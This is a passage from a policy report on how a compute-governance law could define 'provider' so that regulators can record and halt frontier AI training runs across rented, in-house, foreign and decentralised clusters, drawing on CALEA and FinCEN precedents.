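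**Wholly foreign providers.** The United States has little direct authority over a foreign company that runs its own data centre abroad, but the company probably depends on chips covered by American export rules. The November rule applies to whoever possesses the chips, even if they had no part in importing them, and it covers American chips inside foreign-made servers. Commerce could try to make record-keeping a condition of future chip licences. That would give the government information about foreign clusters, though an operator might not cooperate once it had the chips it needed.

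BIS has been cautious about restricting chips that companies already own. Its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using their existing chips until further notice, without defining "bona fide", according to Holland & Knight (2026). The November rule is stricter. It requires data centres that already supply significant computing to restricted companies to have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, but does not define "significant" for that purpose. A compute mandate for existing foreign clusters would face the same problem of changing the terms after the sale.

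Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to depend on other countries adopting similar rules, and warned that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments. A foreign ministry may not want the US government to know how much computing it rents. If customers moved to non-American providers as a result, the United States would lose the records it has now.

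The duty to declare total use offers a simpler way to cover foreign clusters rented by American developers. Congress could require these developers to declare runs on rented machines anywhere, and to rent above the threshold only from providers that agree by contract to keep records and halt a run when lawfully ordered. This would not help with a foreign developer renting from a foreign provider. In that case the United States would have only its control over chips and whatever agreement it could reach with the country hosting the cluster.

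## Clusters that developers own

A developer can avoid cloud companies, landlords and resellers by buying chips and training on them itself. A definition of provider copied from CALEA would not cover its cluster. Nobody pays the developer for its computing, so it is not operating for hire. The statute, as quoted in Park's *Internet Wiretaps*, applies the capability duty to equipment that serves "a customer or subscriber", and the developer's cluster has neither. The network joining the chips is also closed to outsiders, so it would probably count as a private network, as closed university networks did in the FCC's 2005 order.

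If the developer has other customers, such as people who pay for its chatbot, the duty would apply at most to the machines that answer those customers, not to the machines training the next model. A regulator could argue that these customers make the cluster a service for hire, but they are buying answers from a finished model, and CALEA covers a company only to the extent that it provides the covered service.

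Congress's reasons for excluding private networks in 1994 apply only partly to compute. Police seldom needed to tap bank networks, but private clusters host some of the training that a compute mandate is meant to find. Police could also get bank records under other laws, but that reason applies to compute only if another law makes developers keep records of their training runs. The House committee's security reason applies better, because a developer's cluster contains the model itself, and a shutdown system built for the government would give intruders another way in.

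### How much compute is in-house

Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That share overstates the gap a for-hire definition would leave, because all of them except Meta rent out part of what they own, and the definition would cover that part. Google owns the most, about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

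The gap depends on how much compute each owner keeps for its own AI lab. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that 46 per cent of Google's working chips go to its AI lab, Google DeepMind, with a 90 per cent range of 32 to 67. It estimates that 52 per cent of Meta's go to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33 to 81. Meta uses most of the rest to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

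The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | Compute used | 90 per cent range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies |
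| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own group's data centres |

About half of the 6.1 million total came from developers' own corporate groups, after subtracting the small amounts that Meta and SpaceXAI rented. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the DeepMind and Meta labs together at roughly 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, though its author called the estimates more tentative than Epoch's usual work. If the estimates for both labs err in the same direction, the in-house share of the total could range from about 40 to 60 per cent. Epoch does not estimate compute for the internal labs of Microsoft and Amazon, which would add to the in-house total.

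These figures combine research, training and inference. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, and Epoch found that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments, not final training runs. If the other labs are similar, frontier training runs use only a small part of the in-house compute, though they can still be very large. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used, and its Grok 4 was the largest known run as of July 2026. Its successor, Grok 5, was training at a SpaceX data centre called Colossus II in May 2026, according to a stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026).

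### What counts as owning a cluster

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", partly because outside investors or the data centre's developer may own a share of the site, often through a joint venture or a company set up to hold that one asset. Some of xAI's data centres have shared ownership of this kind, and Hyperion, a site Meta is planning, will too.

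A statute that put the duty on the "owner" of a cluster would have to define that term. Suppose a developer sells a cluster of 100,000 H100s to an investment vehicle for about $3 billion and immediately leases it back. The same engineers run the same jobs on the same machines, but the legal owner is now a company that may have no technical staff and sees only rent payments. A for-hire definition would have the same problem, because it would cover the investment vehicle, which is paid for computing equipment but could not identify a run, keep records of it or halt it.

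These leases can be very large. SpaceWar, a military space news site, reported that SpaceX had disclosed a compute lease involving about $20.2 billion in payments to a firm run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX board member. The law should apply to whoever runs the machines, even if someone else holds legal title to them. If the developer stopped paying and the investors took the chips back, the duty could pass to them along with control.

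A cloud company that owns an AI developer can draw the line between "cloud" and "internal" compute where it likes. Google counts most business use of its Gemini models as part of its cloud operation, so by Epoch's estimate about a third of the compute in Google Cloud's half serves DeepMind's models. A law that exempted everything outside the cloud business would let Google decide what was exempt. Basing the line on legal entities would not help much, because SpaceX.AI LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, might count as its parent's customer, while DeepMind, a division of Google, might not. The statute should treat companies under common control as one.

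### An owner that rents to a rival

A developer's own cluster can quickly become a rented one, as happened at SpaceX's Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch, the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 began work in September 2024, and the finished site is equivalent to about 276,000 H100s. Measured in 8-bit arithmetic, that is more than five times the speed threshold for reporting clusters under Executive Order 14110. Epoch assumes that xAI had all of Colossus 1 until May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent the whole site, and part of Colossus II, to Anthropic, a rival developer.

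Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Under a for-hire definition, the site would have been exempt for about 20 months and then covered because SpaceX decided to rent it out. SpaceX would have had to install monitoring tools while Anthropic was starting to use the capacity in May and June. The duty might also lapse. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under its contracts with SpaceX, which run into 2029. But after initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

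Colossus II is harder still, because SpaceX said in its filing that it was training Grok 5 there while selling some of the site's capacity to Anthropic. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, a French article on the filing, reported that SpaceX acknowledged that balancing its own needs against its customer's was operationally complex. If the definition covered a company only to the extent that it serves customers, SpaceX would need tools to identify and halt Anthropic's training but not its own. The set of machines covered by the law would change each time SpaceX moved chips between its own work and Anthropic's.

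The arrangement would also give a developer official records of a competitor's training and a tested way to stop it. SpaceX, as the operator, probably already has much of this information and control, but a mandate should not make them easier to abuse. It could require SpaceX to separate the staff who handle the records from those who develop Grok, and to log every use of the shutdown tool for inspectors.

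Google also rents chips from SpaceX. Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire* reported that Google was paying about $920 million a month for some 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026. Google described the deal as a way to meet demand for its business products, which suggests inference more than training. But if Google did split a training run between its own chips and SpaceX's, only Google could calculate its total compute.

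### Ways to include owners

Congress could treat a company that supplies its own computing as a provider, as Heim and colleagues do. Egan and Heim suggested more tentatively that large technology companies could monitor and record their own use if their in-house capacity could exceed the threshold.

The illustrative clause in the section on rewriting the carrier test covers these companies with the words "including itself". Some of the provider's duties would then serve no purpose, since Meta does not need to verify its own identity or payment details. Recording compute use would still be valuable. Epoch's analysts, working from company filings and other public sources, can only say that DeepMind used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google's own systems must record which jobs run on which chips, because software has to assign them. A duty to keep those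 logs and total them by model would give a much more precise figure. But an in-house lab may not receive a bill, so the law could not rely on billing records as Heim and colleagues do for cloud customers.

A mandate could instead put the duty on whoever possesses a large cluster, as Executive Order 14110 did for reporting. This avoids the word "customer", which would have exempted in-house clusters from the operator section of California's SB 1047. It also covers the leaseback, because the developer possesses the machines before and after the sale. It would have covered Colossus 1 from the day it opened, whoever was using it.

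The order required only a report, which almost any possessor can provide. A capability mandate would require more, and possession can be ambiguous when one company holds the machines and another runs the software. Congress could write "possess and operate", or use the administrative control test from the clause. The two tests would give the same result for most in-house clusters.

A possession rule would also cover large clusters that never train a frontier model. Meta trains its recommendation systems on thousands of chips, and Epoch thinks about half of Meta's working AI compute goes to such uses. Registering those clusters would be a small burden for Meta. The duty to identify training runs would be harder to apply if the law counted only operations, because Meta's recommendation models use the same kind of neural network as its language models. The law would have to specify whether a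 very large recommendation model counts.

Congress could also regulate the developer directly by requiring any company that trains a model above a set size to record the training run and be able to stop it, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. Of these approaches, only this one covers a run split between owned and rented machines without a separate reporting system. But the requirement applies once a developer decides to train a covered model, and the government would rely on the developer to disclose that decision.

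### A provider that checks itself

One reason to involve providers is to check what developers report about themselves. At Abilene, the government could compare OpenAI's account of a run with Oracle's records. At Colossus II, if SpaceX reported on Grok 5 as both developer and provider, its records would not be an independent check. A legal duty could still make them more reliable than a press release, since staff would risk penalties for falsifying logs.

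Outside auditors could supply some of the missing independence by comparing the logged jobs with the total computing a cluster could have done. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 47 million chip-hours at 30 per cent utilisation (see the section on size thresholds). A cluster of 100,000 H100s can supply 216 million in a 90-day quarter, so leaving the run out of the logs would leave more than a fifth of the cluster's capacity unaccounted for. But Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate. The same run would use about 0.6 per cent of that fleet's quarterly capacity, little enough to pass as maintenance or idle time. At the largest owners, auditors would have to check individual jobs, perhaps by choosing data halls at random and comparing their electricity use with the jobs listed for them.

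The 100,000-chip cluster could also finish the run in about 20 days, so even a quarterly audit might find it only after the model existed. Evaluators stationed inside the developer, with permanent access to its systems, could learn of a run while it was happening. The cost would be manageable because so few companies own clusters this large. But the evaluators would see the developer's most valuable secrets, and they might grow close to the people they were watching. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose and pay them, and the law should let them report to the government without the developer's permission.

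Requiring a developer's suppliers to report would give the government a source outside the company. Chipmakers can report how many chips they delivered, and electricity companies can report how much power a site draws. Google designs the chips that provide about three-quarters of its computing power, but Broadcom supplies them to Google. Epoch counts those chips largely from Broadcom's revenue, so Broadcom could confirm the numbers. A leasing company could confirm what it owns and where, though one run by a member of the developer's board would be a poor independent source. These sources can show that a cluster exists and roughly how large it is, but not what it is training, so they work best as a check on the owner's logs.

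None of these replies fully solves the problem of halting a run. At a rented cluster, the cloud operator can carry out a lawful order to suspend the developer without the developer's agreement. At an in-house cluster, the company that receives the order is the one that wants the run to continue. An embedded evaluator can confirm whether the run has stopped, and a court can impose heavy fines if it has not. The remaining option is to have the electricity company cut off the site, which has the same drawbacks as in a rented building.

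### Regulating the developer alone

The provider route arguably adds nothing when developers own their clusters. It is meant to bring in a second company, and here there is none, so a provider's duty is just a developer's duty under a confusing name. SB 1047 largely followed this logic in its section on developers. One law with one responsible company would be easier to understand, and the developer is the only party that knows what a run is for.

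This is a good argument against making owners perform a cloud company's customer checks on themselves, but a weaker one against a duty attached to the cluster. The government can use sales and electricity records to confirm that a large cluster exists before anyone trains on it, whereas a law for developers depends on the company admitting that it is training a covered model. A company that wrongly decided its model fell below the threshold, or called it a recommendation system, would believe it had no duty and might keep no records. A cluster duty would require logs that an inspector could use to check the company's decision.

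The Colossus sites are another reason to cover developers that own their clusters. An owner that had built logging and shutdown tools for its own training would already have most of what it needed when it took a paying tenant. If only developers had to build these tools, each tenant would build its own version and take it away when its lease ended.

For in-house clusters, the provider's duties can be light. The owner would register the cluster, keep the job logs and maintain the ability to halt a run, while the law on developers would cover testing and model safety. If that law already required a shutdown capability, as SB 1047 would have done, one system could satisfy both requirements. A country with no such law would have to rely more on the cluster duties, and it would need the auditors or evaluators from the start, because it would otherwise have little more than the owner's records.

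## Decentralised compute networks

Every definition so far assumes that a company runs the machines, but some networks pool chips that belong to many unrelated owners, and a regulator may struggle to find anyone in charge. People use "decentralised compute" to mean two different things.

Akash and io.net are marketplaces that match chip owners with renters, who often pay in the network's own cryptocurrency. The renter gets ordinary machines and decides what to run on them. Each machine has an operator and a customer, so a mandate can treat these rentals much like other resale.

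Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Templar have built training protocols, which are rules and software that let machines belonging to many owners train one model over the internet. Nobody rents all the machines, and participants may join or leave during the run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes this community-driven training from a hyperscaler's training across its own sites, where one company controls every machine.

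### Training with little communication

In ordinary training, chips combine their changes to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) after every step, and household connections are far too slow for that. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

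Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer. In DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023 and several of these networks have adapted, the process has four steps:

1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. It trains that copy alone, on its own share of the data, for H steps.
3. It works out how far its copy has moved from the starting point.
4. The participants exchange these changes, average them, update the shared model and start again.

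The data each participant has to send is:

> data sent = (total steps ÷ H) × parameters × bits per parameter

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each parameter's change takes 32 bits, so that one exchange is 320 billion bits. A participant that exchanges after every step sends 32 trillion bits over 100 steps, which takes about six days at 60 Mbit/s. Exchanging only once, at the end, cuts this to about 90 minutes, and storing each change in 8 bits cuts it further to 22 minutes. Prime Intellect used these settings for its INTELLECT-1 model, whose participants trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

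Templar's method cuts the data further. Its participants send only the largest one in every 64 changes and carry the rest over to the next round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) reports that this makes each exchange 146 times smaller. Participants also exchange only every 30 steps, so each sends more than 4,000 times less data than it would by sending every change at every step.

These savings lower the model's quality somewhat, because the copies drift apart while they train separately. Epoch AI interprets the experiments as showing that going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the computing. If the pattern held, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

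Pluralis Research splits a model among participants instead of giving each one a full copy. Each participant holds a few layers, processes the data and passes the result on, so people can contribute consumer graphics cards too small to hold the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting a model this way gets easier as the model grows, because doubling the width of its layers gives each participant four times as much computing to do but only twice as much data to send. The paper tests the system only on fairly small models.

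### The largest runs

The table lists the best-documented runs up to July 2026, with INTELLECT-1, from 2024, as a starting point. The FLOP figure for INTELLECT-1 comes from Epoch AI, and the figure for Covenant-72B comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The other two use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

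| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Total FLOP | Participants | Open to anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 machines at once | No |
| Consilience (first run) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | No |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, through Templar | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, up to 20 at once | Yes |
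| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines | Yes |

Covenant-72B was open only to people with suitable equipment. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. They say participants used ordinary internet links, limited to 500 "Mb/s" for downloads and 110 for uploads, and spent about 70 seconds per round on communication. But downloading 19 other participants' updates at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes, so the limits were probably in megabytes, which are eight times larger. Connections that fast are closer to a data centre's than a household's. Pluralis-8B is better evidence that home computers can take part, since most of its participants used consumer graphics cards, and it reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional H100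 cluster.

The models work reasonably well. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled.

0G Labs (2026), a cryptocurrency company, disputes Covenant's claim to the record, saying it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. That does not establish that its run used more compute than Covenant's, because compute also depends on how long the model was trained. In March 2026, 0G Labs said it had begun to retrain the model in public.

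Covenant-72B, which had at most 20 participants, used about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ operations within 90 days would take more than 1,000 participants working at once, each with eight B200s at 30 per cent utilisation, even before counting losses from drift.

### Growth and its doubters

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued from December 2025, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

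Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks will train frontier models, because they would have to attract enormous amounts of hardware. Its two comparisons give very different upper limits on the size of a training run. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. People joined Folding@home to help research, while Bitcoin pays its participants, so the size of a training network may depend on how much it can pay.

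Decentralised training runs in 2026 have not kept up with the trend. Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs in 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B exceeded that range. Twentyfold growth a year would have produced a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by July. But seven months is a short period, and a single large project could restore the trend.

Decentralised networks would reach a fixed legal threshold much sooner than they would catch up with frontier training. If their training compute grew twentyfold a year, a network could pass 10²⁶ operations about 21 months after Covenant-72B, around the end of 2027. If the mandate's threshold rose with frontier training, networks would not reach it until the 2030s.

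Some people may also accept the inefficiency for political reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called decentralised training a "political technology" that lets people outside the big companies take part, according to BTC-ECHO's German article *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*.

Unlike Epoch AI, Rahman at MIRI asks what one rich developer could do with its own scattered machines. Rahman's simulations suggest that the developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, though at a much higher cost than in one data centre. The result depends on extrapolating from experiments with at most 16 copies of far smaller models, and Rahman describes the figures above 10²⁶ operations as very uncertain.

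This developer is easier to cover than a volunteer network because it has administrative control of every site. A rule that counts linked sites as one cluster would cover it. The difficulty is finding the sites. Rahman recommends tracking chips, limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and rewarding whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments could lower the size at which clusters need monitoring, but that this would make the tracking more intrusive.

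### Who controls a run?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes peer-to-peer training as having no single point of control that a regulator could target. It also cites Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, who argues that regulating AI compute would mean controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic. This is a strong objection to a law that tries to monitor every computation, but a frontier mandate has to cover only the largest runs. In the decentralised runs so far, some people had much more control than others.

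Each chip holder controls only their own machines. At the chip speed implied for Abilene, a Covenant-72B participant's eight B200s can perform about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,500 times less than a threshold of 10²⁰. The treaty threshold of 16 H100s would cover that participant, but not the owner of a consumer card. Even if a mandate covered a participant, halting them would achieve little, because others could usually fill the gap. In an average round of Covenant-72B, 24 participants submitted updates and the system used 17 of them. Training of Pluralis-8B continued through 607 departures.

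The coordinator can do much more. Pluralis ran a program called the Authorizer, which decided which machines could join the cluster and assigned each to part of the model. Pluralis also kept the first and last parts of the model on cloud machines that it operated, and monitored participants' use of their chips. It could therefore have identified the run, kept records of it and stopped it, although Avraham and colleagues say that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster. Covenant-72B depended on a validator, a program that scored participants' updates and chose which to include, so whoever operated it could have rejected every update. That would have been less final than Pluralis stopping its run, because each Covenant-72B participant had a complete copy of the model and could have continued elsewhere.

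Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for work on AI projects. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the Rao Foundation operates the computers that maintain the network's ledger, and only a group called the Triumvirate can upgrade it. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves aims to end this central control by about December 2027. A duty on the foundation would cover the payments and the ledger but not the training. Shutting down the ledger would also interrupt every other project on the network.

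It is unclear how much power the network's leaders have over a single project. In April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of suspending the project's payments and called the network "decentralization theatre". Steeves replied that he cannot suspend such payments. Whichever account is correct, a coordinator that can leave a network can avoid any duty that the law places on the network's foundation.

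The software's authors may have no control after they publish it, because anyone can copy open-source training software and start a run without the authors knowing. But if a live run admits only machines with the authors' approved version, as the Authorizer's software check could allow, the authors control that run because they operate the check.

Tracing payments works for a marketplace, where one customer pays for the machines and knows what the machines are doing. On Bittensor, the network creates new tokens and distributes them to projects, so a run may have no paying customer. A sponsor who funds a run directly would know about it and could withdraw the money, but participants might continue for a while without pay.

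### The peer-to-peer wiretap proposals

American officials have already tried to extend a capability mandate to software with no operator in the middle. As Savage reported in *Wiretapped phones, now Internet?* (2010), they wanted Congress to require all services that enable communication to be technically able to comply with a wiretap order. These included software such as Skype that let users exchange messages directly. The developer was the obvious company to make such software tappable. According to ZwillGen's *DOJ and FBI Plan to Seek Sweeping Changes to CALEA in 2011* (2010), foreign companies would also have needed a presence in the United States.

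In eWEEK's *Obama Administration Internet Wiretap Plans Dredge Up Old Debate*, an FBI spokesman defended the plan, saying police had struggled for decades to keep up with communications technology. A critic in the same article said the change would make people more vulnerable to third parties and to government misuse. In Reason's *Feds Frustrated With Their Inability to Wiretap This Here New-Fangled Internet Thing*, James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the proposal challenged "fundamental elements of the Internet revolution", including its decentralised design.

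*Overhaul of wiretap law could target Internet users* (Savage, 2013) reported that by May 2013 the Obama administration was close to backing a revised FBI plan to fine companies that did not comply with wiretap orders. Susan Landau, who had written a book on the risks of wiretapping technology, granted in *Susan Landau on Obama Administration's New Wiretapping Proposal* that the fines seemed reasonable "on the face of it". Congress enacted neither version of the plan.

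The objection about decentralised design applies to training networks. A law requiring every network to have a central off switch would effectively ban networks without a coordinator, including thousands of small research projects. Fines for disobeying an order to stop a training run would be less intrusive, because a coordinator could choose how to stop it. However, fines would not work if the organiser had released the software and was no longer involved.

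### The control test for cryptocurrency

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, has had to decide who is responsible when software moves money. Businesses that transmit money for others must register with FinCEN and follow anti-money-laundering rules. In May 2019 it published guidance on how those rules apply to cryptocurrency, including wallets, the programs or services people use to hold and spend cryptocurrency.

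Katten's *FinCEN Publishes Guidance Pertaining to Certain Business Models Involving Convertible Virtual Currencies* lists the four factors for a wallet provider: who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over the money. Katten found no indication that any factor weighs more than the others.

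The test distinguishes between hosted and "unhosted" wallets, which may look the same to a user. A company that hosts wallets controls its customers' money, while an unhosted wallet is software on the user's own device. JD Supra's *Tying It All Together* explains that people who provide unhosted wallets are not money transmitters if the user is buying things on their own behalf. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory* points out that the result does not depend on the technology. Calling an application decentralised does not settle the matter either, since Debevoise's *Applying the Bank Secrecy Act Framework* (2019) warns that the owners or operators of some decentralised applications may have to register.

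A similar test for compute would leave out an author who only publishes training software. It would cover a coordinator that decides which machines join or runs a part the model cannot work without. Judging by its 2026 run, Pluralis would meet the test if its runs were large enough. So would whoever operated the validator for a run like Covenant-72B.

FinCEN's phrase "total independent control" would be a poor choice for a compute law. If three people had to agree before anyone could stop a run, none of them would have total independent control. The same problem could arise with a group such as the Triumvirate. A better wording would cover anyone who, "alone or together with others", can decide which machines join a run or can end it.

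This would also fill a gap in the illustrative clause in the section on rewriting the carrier test. The clause's definition of a cluster depends on machines being "networked closely enough to work on one training run", which could now describe computers on different continents. Nobody has administrative control of all of those computers. The clause lets the Secretary add people who supply computing power in another way, but a coordinator may supply none.

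### Measuring the gap

No documented decentralised run comes close to the frontier, so excluding these networks today would exempt almost no frontier training. Covering their participants would burden hundreds of people and yield very little information. Congress could instead give the agency power to cover coordinators, and the agency could wait to use it until a network was large enough.

The most useful measurement is the computing speed a network can sustain. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes an average of 1.3 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. In December 2025, Epoch AI put Templar, the largest active network it found, at 9 × 10¹⁷, about 14 times too slow. The agency could reasonably start writing rules when a network reaches two or three times Templar's speed, because at twentyfold annual growth the remaining gap would close in about seven months.

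The measurement should include reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by generating many answers and learning from the ones that score best. Most of that work is generating answers, which separate machines can do without constantly exchanging updates. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate answers for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Those machines used about four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model. A network could therefore contribute a large share of a model's training before it could do the initial training.

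An agency can monitor open networks without new legal powers, because they publish much of the information it needs. Lidin and colleagues counted Covenant-72B's participants from Bittensor's public ledger, though the count is approximate because one owner could register several identities. Pluralis published a dashboard for its network. A private network would publish nothing, so the agency would still need chip sales records and informants to find it.

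## Which frontier training each definition would reach

Decentralised networks are still too small to train a frontier model, so a definition's success depends on how it treats the few large companies that can train one. Those companies get their chips in different ways, and the arrangements became more complicated during 2026.

### How the leading developers get their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rented their computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, while Google, Meta and xAI mainly used machines owned by their own corporate groups. The table shows some of the largest sites each developer uses, based on Epoch AI's *Data centers* and *Largest data center compute*. Epoch lists who owns and uses the chips, but not who runs the building and the cluster, so for sites other than Abilene we assume that an American chip owner runs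 both.

| Developer | Large sites it uses | Chip owner | Runs the building | Runs the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas; Fairwater Atlanta | Oracle; Microsoft | Crusoe; Microsoft | Oracle; Microsoft |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana; Colossus 1, Memphis | Amazon; SpaceX | Amazon; SpaceX | Amazon; SpaceX |
| Google | Papillion, Nebraska, and other Google sites | Google | Google | Google |
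| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| xAI | Colossus II, Memphis | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Alibaba | Its own sites in China; rented sites in South-East Asia | Alibaba; unclear abroad | Alibaba; foreign companies | Alibaba; unclear abroad |
| Covenant-72B (decentralised) | Machines of at least 70 participants | Each participant | Each participant or its landlord | Each participant, with a validator choosing which updates to use |

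The assumption is well supported at Colossus 1, because SpaceX's stock market filing, which Willison quoted, calls the contracts with Anthropic "Cloud Services Agreements".

Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, is the hardest to classify. It has its own cloud business in China, but it was reportedly training models in South-East Asian data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese companies, and it is unclear from the *Financial Times* report who runs the machines there from day to day.

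The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic describe sites that are already working, but some of the capacity the two companies have ordered will be supplied under different arrangements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reported that Anthropic was buying chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for data centres that other companies will build and operate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a plan for a financing company to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for sites in four states. Augment could not confirm in June that the deal had closed, but Cape Fear Advisors later wrote in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the financing company had bought the chips and carried about $35 billion of debt. It also listed Anthropic's commitment to a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus from TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency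 miner.

OpenAI is moving the same way. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that OpenAI had rented a whole campus without a cloud company in between. It is also still renting computers. ServerNews, in *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, reported a six-year contract for 457 megawatts of capacity from TensorWave, a neocloud, starting in the first half of 2027.

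### Five definitions compared

The first definition covers anyone who sells the use of computers to others, and the second covers whoever controls the building. The third covers anyone who owns or operates AI chips, with no minimum size. The fourth covers whoever runs a cluster that can perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about 50,000 H100s. The fifth covers only companies that a regulator names. To make this last definition testable, suppose that in early 2026 a regulator named the five hyperscalers that owned most of the world's AI computing power: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

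In the next table, "covered" means that the definition puts the duty on a company that could identify, record and halt the developer's own training at the sites listed above. "Partly" means that it does so only at some sites, or that the company it covers could do only some of these things. The table compares only the wording of the definitions, so it assumes that every country hosting a cluster has adopted the same one. In practice, an American law would have little direct authority over Alibaba.

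| Developer | Sells computing | Controls the building | Owns or operates chips | Runs a large cluster | On the regulator's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered | Partly | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly |
| Google | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Meta | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| xAI | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed |
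| Alibaba | Partly | Partly | Covered | Partly | Missed |
| Covenant-72B | Missed | Missed | Partly | Missed | Missed |

A definition based on selling computing would miss the training of Gemini and Grok 5, even though Google's and xAI's corporate groups both sell a great deal of computing. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reported that SpaceX makes its AI money mainly by renting capacity to developers such as Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. But a definition modelled on CALEA applies only to the extent that a company provides the covered service, and no customer is paying for the training of Gemini or Grok 5. Congress could extend the duty to everything a seller does with its machines, which would cover Google and xAI but still miss Meta's own clusters.

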